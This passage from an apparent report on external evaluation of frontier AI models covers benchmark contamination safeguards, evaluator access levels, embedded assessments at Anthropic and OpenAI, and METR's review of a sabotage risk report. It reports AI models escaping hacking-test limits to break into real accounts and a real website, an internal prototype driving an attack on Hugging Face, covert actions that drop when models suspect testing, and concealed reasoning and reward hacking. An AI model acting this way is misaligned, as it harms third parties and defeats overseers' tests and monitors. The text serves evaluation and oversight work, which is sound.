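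The program is still small. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that it launched on July 27, 2026, with three tests and results from one model. The first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in video. NIST plans four phases of growth and eventually hundreds of tests, but it warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. Participation is voluntary, and the first tasks mostly measure whether models are useful to scientists and public safety workers, so for now AITE provides little information about dangerous abilities. Even with hidden data, a developer could also submit several versions of a model and advertise the one that happened to score best, unless NIST limited submissions.

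CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, worked with the company Scale AI to build DualChem, a private test in a more dangerous subject. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, and the best got roughly 67% right. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, argues that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test better than the subject.

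### SecureBio's precautions

SecureBio can't keep all its tests private because it licenses some to developers. One precaution it lists for every model assessment is a holdout set, a group of tasks that it shares with no outside organization. It regularly runs models on these tasks and compares the results with those on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the shared tasks, the developer may have trained on them, intentionally or not.

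SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests. A canary string is a unique, meaningless piece of text, so a model that can complete it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. A developer can also search its training data for the string and delete any document containing it before training. The method fails if somebody copies or paraphrases a question without including the string. A model may also have learned the questions without being able to recite the string, so failing to complete it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen them. SecureBio separately checks whether any of its tasks have leaked publicly.

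When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and scoring information for every task. The developer could try to work out the answers, but this would be expensive for questions that only a few specialists can answer. SecureBio also reports overall scores instead of results for each task, which makes it harder for the developer to find the questions its model got wrong and train on them. The developer can still use the overall scores to choose the best-scoring version of its model.

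SecureBio forbids companies from training on any part of its evaluations. Outside evaluators can rarely search a developer's training data, so they would have to detect a violation indirectly, and the holdout set is the best way to do so.

These restrictions also limit what a developer can learn about its model's faults. SecureBio partly makes up for this by having its scientists talk to the model. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours with the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints, and SecureBio published their findings, including that some changes of wording weakened the model's refusals. OpenAI could work on that problem without knowing which benchmark questions GPT-5.5 had failed.

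The protection is weaker when developers run the tests themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives a developer's own results on the July 2026 versions of two SecureBio tests. The developer used the 107 text-only questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which had 279 questions in total, and all 100 text-only questions from a test on human pathogens. It presumably had the correct answers for scoring, and it could see which questions its model missed. SecureBio then has to rely on the contract, the canary strings and its holdout set. Because the versions are dated, readers can at least identify which questions the developer used. The virology test had 322 questions when SecureBio ran it on GPT-5.5 in April, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

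SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report gives overall scores but doesn't compare scores on the holdout tasks with scores on the others, so readers have to trust that SecureBio's regular checks found nothing alarming. Publishing the two scores separately would let readers judge the gap and reveal almost nothing about the questions.

### Testing without revealing the questions

A holdout set can leak while the evaluator is using it. Outsiders usually test a closed model over the internet, so their questions pass through the developer's computers, where the company could record them. The developer could instead give evaluators the model's weights, but it will rarely do so because someone could steal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods don't protect either side's privacy well enough, especially the evaluator's.

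*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Both sides placed their material in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Each side approved the code before it ran, and the hardware supplied cryptographic evidence that the enclave was protecting their material.

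The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the benchmark consortium MLCommons. The auditing nonprofit AVERI ran the MLCommons questions. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, which Anthropic and UK AISI had tried in 2024 with an old public model and public data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google could not see the model's responses either. Google therefore learns only what the evaluator decides to report.

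This is an improvement for very sensitive questions. Google says that contracts and agreements not to keep logs have long kept outside tests confidential, but an enclave gives evaluators protection they can check. The pilot's enclave ran on Google's cloud service, so the evaluators still depended on Google to some extent. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models. The method can't stop a developer from training on similar tasks or a model from recognizing a test.

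### How to read a holdout result

If a model scores 80% on 40 shared tasks and 60% on 40 holdout tasks, it may have learned the shared tasks in training, but the 20-point gap is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Each score depends partly on which tasks the evaluator happened to include, and with only 40 in each set, the gap could have been much larger or smaller by chance.

The standard error measures how much a result typically varies for this reason. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the squared standard error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To get the standard error of a gap between two separate sets, add the squared errors and take the square root:

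√(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.6 × 0.4/40) = 0.10, or 10 points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. Here it runs from about 0 to 40 points, so the true gap could plausibly be almost nothing or very large. With 200 tasks in each set and the same scores, the standard error would fall to about 4.5 points and the interval would narrow to about 11 to 29. The evaluator could then be fairly confident that the gap is real, but would still be unsure of its size.

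Running the same 40 tasks repeatedly would not solve the problem, because it would show how consistently the model handles those tasks, not how well it would do on similar ones. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST calls the first measure benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The two can differ greatly. The Canadian institute calculates that a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for its accuracy on similar questions.

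SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% plus or minus 0.6 points on World-Class Biology, its test of very rare expertise, after at least ten runs. That margin is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With only 96 questions, the standard error for performance on similar questions could be as high as 5 points. If SecureBio split the questions evenly into a shared set and a holdout set, a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. Holdout comparisons are least informative for small specialist tests like this one, which are also expensive to write.

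The two sets must also be equally hard. If the holdout tasks in the example were harder, a model that had seen neither set could produce the same 20-point gap, and the evaluator might wrongly accuse the developer. If they were easier, they could hide real contamination. The simplest precaution is to write all the tasks before assigning them to the two sets at random, though chance can still leave small sets unequal. Evaluators can check by giving both sets to human experts or to an older model that finished training before the test existed. If the older model gets 55% on the shared tasks and 40% on the holdout tasks, most of the newer model's 20-point gap is probably due to a difference in difficulty.

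A holdout set can reveal that a model has memorized the shared tasks, or that a developer chose a version because it happened to score well on them. But even a perfectly matched holdout set can miss problems that affect both sets. Training on similar tasks, or cheating that exploits a weakness they share, would probably raise both scores. A model that recognizes one set as a test will probably recognize the other. To find these problems, evaluators need different kinds of tasks, and people to read records of what the model did.

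### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, very hard problems written by mathematicians. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. OpenAI then announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch did not disclose this until the day of the o3 announcement.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. A contractor for Epoch complained in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in reply and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that a holdout set OpenAI had not seen allowed Epoch to check models' abilities independently.

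FrontierMath's holdout set was unfinished and would be only partly hidden from OpenAI. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. It would receive the statements of those 50 problems but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

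Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. It admitted that its agreement with OpenAI had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

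The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the statements of the holdout problems. He wanted to know how o3 would do on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection was fair. Withholding the solutions makes it harder to train directly on the answers, but a company that has the statements can still hire mathematicians to solve the problems or train its models on similar ones.

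Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, and its access to the problems does not by itself mean that the 25% score was wrong. But when OpenAI announced the score, Epoch did not have a finished holdout set to check it, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own verbal promise. OpenAI's competitors were also at a disadvantage because they could not study the problems that OpenAI could.

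Epoch set up a better holdout for Tier 4, a later group of 50 even harder problems. It published two and kept 48 private. OpenAI has access to 28 of the private problems, while Epoch withholds the statements and solutions of the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight were in the holdout set. The model therefore solved 25% of the holdout problems and 11% of the problems shared with OpenAI, the opposite of what contamination would produce. This is reassuring, but with so few problems the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so the result can't rule out a small advantage on the shared problems, especially if the holdout problems happened to be easier.

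The June 2026 corrections left FrontierMath with 338 problems, twelve of them public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

Epoch AI has since built tests with no known answers to leak. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch sells access to these programs and promises to offer it uniformly, with no exclusive deals. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the work. In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) added 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

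With this design, Epoch can publish the problems and still be sure that no model has memorized the solutions. But Epoch removes a problem from the Open Problems set once anyone solves it, because later models could look up the answer, so the set can't give a lasting score for comparing models. The set also includes only problems whose solutions a program can check, which leaves out much of mathematics. The approach would be hard to copy in biosecurity, where publishing an unsolved problem in weapons research and inviting solutions would itself be dangerous.

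## Getting enough access to check a developer

An evaluator learns little from even a secret, well-designed test if it runs on the wrong version of a model or if there are only a few days to run it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. A developer can be generous with one of these and strict with another, but the usefulness of each often depends on the others. An evaluator with only two days, for example, can't make much use of a long report on the training data.

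An evaluator with poor access may miss a dangerous ability or tendency in a model (a false negative), or may report a danger that doesn't exist or exaggerate a real one (a false positive). False negatives are usually the bigger worry, because when a model doesn't do something dangerous in a test, it may be unable or unwilling to do it, or a filter may have blocked it, and an evaluator with little access often can't tell which.

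### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with only the public interface tests the same product as any customer. That is enough to prove that the product can do something harmful, because a working attack is good evidence no matter who carries it out. But it is a poor way to show that a model is safe, because refusals and filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the evaluator from running enough trials. An alarming answer may also be a false positive if it came from a web page that the product looked up. The evaluator also can't start testing until the product is already on sale.

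Before release, a developer can give evaluators a version without safeguards. The developer turns off the filters that screen questions and answers, and supplies a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. If this version fails at a dangerous task, it probably lacks the ability. Its visible reasoning may also show whether it held back on purpose. Charnock and colleagues still call this black-box access, because evaluators see only the model's input and output text. Results from this version can exaggerate the risk from the finished product, so evaluators also need to test the version with safeguards.

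Black-box testing can easily miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations include no misbehavior is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 conversations without misbehavior, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 bad conversations per million.

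This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, gives evidence that it may not. In Apollo's joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results suggest that suspecting a test improves a model's behavior, and they are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. The evidence comes from a single model. Evaluators who could only read o3's answers couldn't have run the experiment.

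Partial access to a model's internals, called grey-box access, makes rare behavior easier to find. For example, the developer can reveal the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. An evaluator who can only sample answers would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. The probabilities let the evaluator calculate how likely that answer is, but only for one exact wording. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which may bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. However, fine-tuning may also teach the model something new, which would be a false positive if customers can't fine-tune the model themselves.

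White-box access adds the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works, and lets evaluators change them. Anthropic has this access to its own models. In Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs that the model suspected a test at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for suspicions the model voiced. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed most of this. But tools for reading activations also produce errors. A tool meant to detect suspicion of a test might also react when the model is reading about exams.

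Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get access to a model's activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or test awareness. It also wants them to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from these rules, but much of its evidence comes from developers' own reports. There is less evidence about what outsiders would achieve with full access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods came mostly from models that anyone can download.

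Evaluators usually see a model near the end of its training, when it may have learned to hide a bad behavior rather than stop it. Earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model) can reveal this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites research on o3 in which the model's stated suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. A series of checkpoints lets evaluators estimate when a behavior appeared. Providing checkpoints disrupts training fairly little, because evaluators can test them while it continues. Evaluators may still miss a behavior that appeared and disappeared between checkpoints, or report a problem that later training corrected.

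Some models never reach outside testers because the company doesn't plan to release them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most to drive the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype not planned for release. Even excellent tests of OpenAI's release candidates would not have covered it.

Company records let evaluators check the developer as well as the model. These records include descriptions of the training data, results of internal tests, incident logs, and the settings and tools the model will have when deployed. A developer giving minimal access may only answer evaluators' questions with yes or no. OpenAI, for example, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With full test reports and transcripts, evaluators can see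 for themselves whether the company's tests were too weak to find a problem.

Records are also necessary for explaining why a model misbehaved. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, for a more thorough investigation, to remove parts of the data and see whether the behavior changes. But records have gaps, because people don't write everything down and the company may choose what to hand over. An old log can also make a company look worse than it is if it describes a fault that engineers have since fixed.

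Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. Access Level 1 includes visible reasoning, basic information and black-box access without safeguards. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed account of the company's own tests. Level 3 adds full access to the model's internals, complete internal reports and a breakdown of the training data. They think developers can clearly provide Level 2 today, but that evaluating a minor update to an existing model may need only Level 1. The levels are convenient, but evaluators won't always need everything in one. For example, someone checking how a company controls its staff's use of unreleased models needs a lot of records and may have little use for activations.

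### Time, staff and computing power

The 20 business days mentioned in AEF-1 also appear in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an appropriate minimum for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run their existing tests and try well-known attacks, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a run that failed because of a software fault. They are therefore likely to find obvious problems and miss others.

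More time also reduces false positives, because evaluators can check a surprising result before they report it. With extra time, they can discover that an apparently harmless flaw is serious, as CAISI did when it tested ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped the team understand how the system worked before attacking the released version. The main drawback of a longer evaluation, apart from delaying the release, is that the developer may keep changing the model. After 20 days, the version the evaluators tested may differ considerably from the one customers get.

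How much an evaluation can accomplish depends on the number of evaluators as well as the number of days. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same as the time increases, but four experts can do more in 10 days than one expert can in 20. Developers can partly make up for a short evaluation by giving evaluators token probabilities, which reduce the number of trials needed for a reliable result.

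Computing power can be a limit too. When three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol in six days. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They needed this because they had about 1,300 records of individual AI agents' actions, many of them millions of tokens long, and other AI agents had to do most of the reading. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. With that much computing power, the researchers were probably limited most by the time of people who could judge the results.

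### Leaks, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone with a model's token probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and someone who knows how its filters work could help criminals evade them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The result is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. Part of it looks like this:

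| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Medium | n/a | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | n/a | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | n/a | Medium | Low | High |
| See evaluation results | n/a | Low | Medium | High |

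Hurel and colleagues find that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. They call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix also doesn't separate the risk that evaluators add from the risk that already exists. For example, it rates the risk of getting around safeguards by asking the model questions as "high", but any customer can try that once a model is on sale.

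Sharing a model with outsiders has led to at least one serious leak. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But evaluators of closed models rarely ask for the weights. They can do most grey-box work, and some white-box work, through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Evaluators would log in with hardware security keys, have access only to what their task requires, and lose that access automatically when the agreed period ends. The developer would record their sessions and screen the people involved, and the contract would require them to destroy data afterward. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse, so these basic precautions matter at all levels of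 access.

For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in the developer's offices on company laptops, with an escort if necessary. Other fields have used similar arrangements for years. In US patent cases, for example, experts may inspect the other side's source code on that side's secured computers. Every inspection is logged, and no copies may leave the room.

None of this stops evaluators from remembering what they learned and using it later at a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join one. US law has a similar rule for certain senior bank examiners, who can't take paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it. Evaluators under such a restriction could even pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a competitor.

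Security controls can also hinder evaluators. If a developer records everything evaluators type, it will see the test questions they want to keep secret. If it can inspect their notes, its staff may be less willing to speak openly to them. It makes sense for the developer to record which systems evaluators opened and what they tried to remove, but not to inspect their questions and notes without a specific reason for suspicion.

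Another objection is that evaluations take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce this burden, and much of the work resembles what a company does for any new employee. The burden is probably heavier for evaluators. Few organizations are qualified to run evaluations, and staff they send to one developer's offices aren't available to test another developer's model before its release.

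### The cyber tests of summer 2026

Developers recently gained another reason for caution, because outside tests can cause harm. On August 4, 2026, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two of its testing partners in which models acted outside the limits of a hacking test.

UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could work like real attackers, and turned off the filters that block hacking requests. It told them which simulated networks they could attack but not how they were allowed to use the open internet. Models from OpenAI and another company then used real accounts and services outside the test. The institute counted 19 such events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. At Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, a setup mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional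 target.

UK AISI stopped the activity within about an hour of noticing it, but by then the evaluation had been running for three days. Irregular had found no effects beyond the website's own data, though its audit was still in progress. OpenAI announced a review of its third-party testing. The review would examine how to identify the riskier tests, when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, and how evaluators should isolate and monitor models. It would also set conditions for stopping a test and clearer rules for reporting incidents.

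The review was justified, because testing a model without safeguards in a realistic setting gives the most information about what it can do but can also do the most damage if the model gets out. The much larger attack on Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own testing, however, so the incidents don't show that outsiders are more careless than developers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. Rules for dangerous tests should therefore apply to the company's own testers too. If OpenAI restricted only its outside partners, it would lose information about its models and leave a larger source of danger unaddressed.

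### How embedded assessment works

Embedded evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and draw evidence from its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the developer give them any further information they ask for unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing. Embedded assessment is most useful for risks that depend on what happens inside the company, such as how much freedom employees give to unreleased models. Outsiders could instead test a copy of the developer's internal systems remotely, but the real systems change constantly and outsiders would have trouble checking that the copy was accurate.

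Each source of evidence makes up for weaknesses in the others. If a company's written policy requires staff to review every serious alert within an hour, evaluators can examine the system to see how long reviews really take, and ask the staff why some take longer. But testing live systems may disrupt other work or set off false alarms. Employees may be careful about what they say, or move sensitive conversations to places where evaluators can't see them. Documents can be incomplete, and lawyers may take a long time to prepare them.

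An assessment with a fixed length is the easiest to plan, but evaluators have to guess how much time they need when they don't yet understand the systems. They may also have no time to follow up an important discovery made in the last few days. With a flexible length, they continue until they have completed certain tests or answered agreed questions with enough confidence. This gives them time to investigate unexpected findings, though the two sides may disagree about when the work is finished. In a continuous assessment, evaluators stay on, so they can watch systems change, respond quickly to an incident and check whether a repair still works months later, but this takes the most staff.

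If evaluators aren't there continuously, someone has to decide when they come:

- Ad hoc assessments happen whenever the developer agrees to one. They are easy to arrange and good for trying out new methods, but a company may invite evaluators mainly when it expects good news.
- Periodic assessments follow a schedule, so evaluators can compare results over time. The company also knows when to tidy up.
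- Event-based assessments follow a serious incident, a large jump in a model's abilities or some other agreed trigger. Evaluators usually depend on the company to tell them that the trigger has occurred.
- Unannounced assessments show more of the company's ordinary behavior, and international nuclear inspectors use them. They are hard to combine with escorts and prepared laptops, and could interrupt an expensive training run.

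The paper recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Where that isn't yet possible, it recommends regular visits of flexible length. This is sensible for companies that change their models and internal tools every few weeks, as long as there are enough evaluators. The 2026 pilots were much smaller.

### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

The first pilot took place at Anthropic. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and METR published an account of the work in March 2026. The tester found several vulnerabilities Anthropic hadn't known about, which suggests that even one outsider can find problems a developer's own checks miss. But this was a single test of part of one system, and plans for a second test were only tentative.

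The investigation of the Hugging Face attack followed in the summer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but spent six in total because OpenAI invited them back twice in August, once to answer questions about the data and once to provide more of it.

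The extra days improved the report considerably. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. One of the mistakes they corrected was about a word the agents often used, which they had thought was the name of a project phase. They learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, that error might have remained.

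More time would not have removed the investigation's other limits. The investigators could describe what the agents did and quote their reasoning, but they couldn't run the main model involved to test whether it would do worse things in other circumstances, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data. The agreed scope excluded how the model came to behave this way in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's plans for repairs.

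OpenAI hosted another pilot during the same weeks, from July 21 to August 11, but the results became public only in October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building.

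They too found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. They also assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings were partly out of date when they finished. A reader in October could not use those findings to judge how well the new system worked. A continuing team could have tested both the fixes and the expanded monitoring.

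Assuming everyone worked full time, the three pilots together amounted to about three months of work for one person. They showed that outsiders can work inside these companies and find things the staff missed, but that was far too little work to conclude that either company's internal controls were adequate.

### Access and closeness

Evaluators who work inside a company can answer some questions that outside tests can't. But they also see the same people every day, depend on their help, and come to understand why a fix is late. That understanding can prevent unfair criticism, but it can also lead to capture.

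The 2026 pilots were probably too short for this, but they brought another pressure. According to a footnote in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, the investigators worried that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this worry, but readers can't tell which passages it changed.

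Rotating evaluators limits personal loyalty to the developer's staff, but each replacement has to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests having colleagues who don't work at the developer's offices periodically review the findings. This is probably the better option for now, because it keeps experienced people in place and adds a reviewer with no personal ties to the staff. It works only if the developer lets the reviewer see enough of the evidence to disagree. It also doesn't address the evaluation organization's wish to be invited back, because the reviewer works for the same organization as the evaluators.

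For the next year or two, evaluators having too little access is likely to be a bigger problem than their becoming too familiar with the developer. That could change if their visits become permanent, as they may under Anthropic's October agreement with METR. Other groups should therefore keep testing released models through the public interface, even though it is the weakest form of access. If a model behaves worse in public than the embedded team suggested in its report, these groups can publish that finding without asking the company.

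## Reviewing a developer's own tests and risk reports

Google can now run METR's research tasks and SecureBio's virology questions on its own models, so an outsider who reruns them mostly checks for mistakes. But outside reviewers can still offer something the company can't, which is an outside opinion on how it ran its tests and whether its conclusion follows from the results. They also have more material to review than before, because some developers now write risk reports, in which they argue how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work. Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy calls for a risk report every three to six months but is vaguer about outside review, which the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

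Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes generating facts from analyzing evidence. CAISI generated a new fact when it broke into ChatGPT Agent. Someone who reviews a risk report mostly analyzes facts that the company has supplied. Buck thinks these jobs require very different skills and doubts that one organization should do both. Buck also suspects that when AI is at its most dangerous, outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts, which would make review the larger part of their work.

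### The steps of a review

A thorough review has six steps:

1. Read the full report alongside the version the public will get. A reviewer who has only the public version can't tell what is missing.
2. List the claims that support the conclusion. Many statements in a long report could be wrong without changing the result, so the reviewer looks for those that would change it.
3. Ask for the evidence behind each of these claims, including original test records, and question the staff who did the work.
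4. Repeat selected tests, especially where a mistake would matter most.
5. State any disagreements, and whether each is serious enough to change the conclusion.
6. Judge whether the redactions (the passages the company removes before publication) would mislead the public.

### METR's review of the pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own that later contributed to a catastrophe, for example by secretly weakening safety research or planting flaws in code. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic produced the report as practice for ones its policy might later require, and published it with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR.

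METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes almost ten weeks of work. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that showed its planned redactions, and it shared its internal team's review soon afterward. The draft covered nine ways a model could cause harm and supported its conclusion with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

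METR then asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions in what it calls an assurance checklist. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities. Another was that METR could get the model to perform about as well as Anthropic had ever seen it perform. METR had first used such a checklist with OpenAI, for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

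A company could answer a checklist carelessly or dishonestly, so METR added two precautions. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account didn't differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence about an organization of Anthropic's size.

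The checklist was most useful when METR followed up on an answer about training. If a company penalizes a model for writing down suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out while behaving just as badly. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have discovered this by testing the model, and it depended on Anthropic to investigate properly and admit the mistake.

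METR did not repeat any of Anthropic's tests for the review. It considered trying the company's monitors, which watch for bad behavior, on METR's own examples, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the examples were too different from what the monitors looked for. METR's earlier time horizon estimate for Opus 4 gave it an independent check on the first claim but not on the other two.

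METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have to work out its deception in writing, where the company would probably notice it. METR replied that a model might learn in training to conceal bad intentions and recognize tests without writing anything about either. Opus 4's good behavior in Anthropic's tests would then be weaker evidence about its goals, so the objection weakened the third claim as well as the second.

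METR also disputed an inference Anthropic had drawn from its data. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against reward hacking whenever it caught the model doing so, which could have taught the model to hide its hacking. Anthropic found that the hacks and the model's mentions of hacking in its reasoning had declined at the same rate, and argued that the mentions would have declined faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacking. METR answered that nobody knows what rates to expect from a model that is learning concealment, so Anthropic's figures could be accurate and still not support its argument.

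METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. This conclusion depends heavily on the first claim, which becomes less true as models improve. A developer reusing the argument for a model that can work alone for many hours would need better evidence for the other two claims.

METR graded its disagreements as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning likely to overturn the main conclusion. It found no critical disagreements. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original 23 issues before it published its report.

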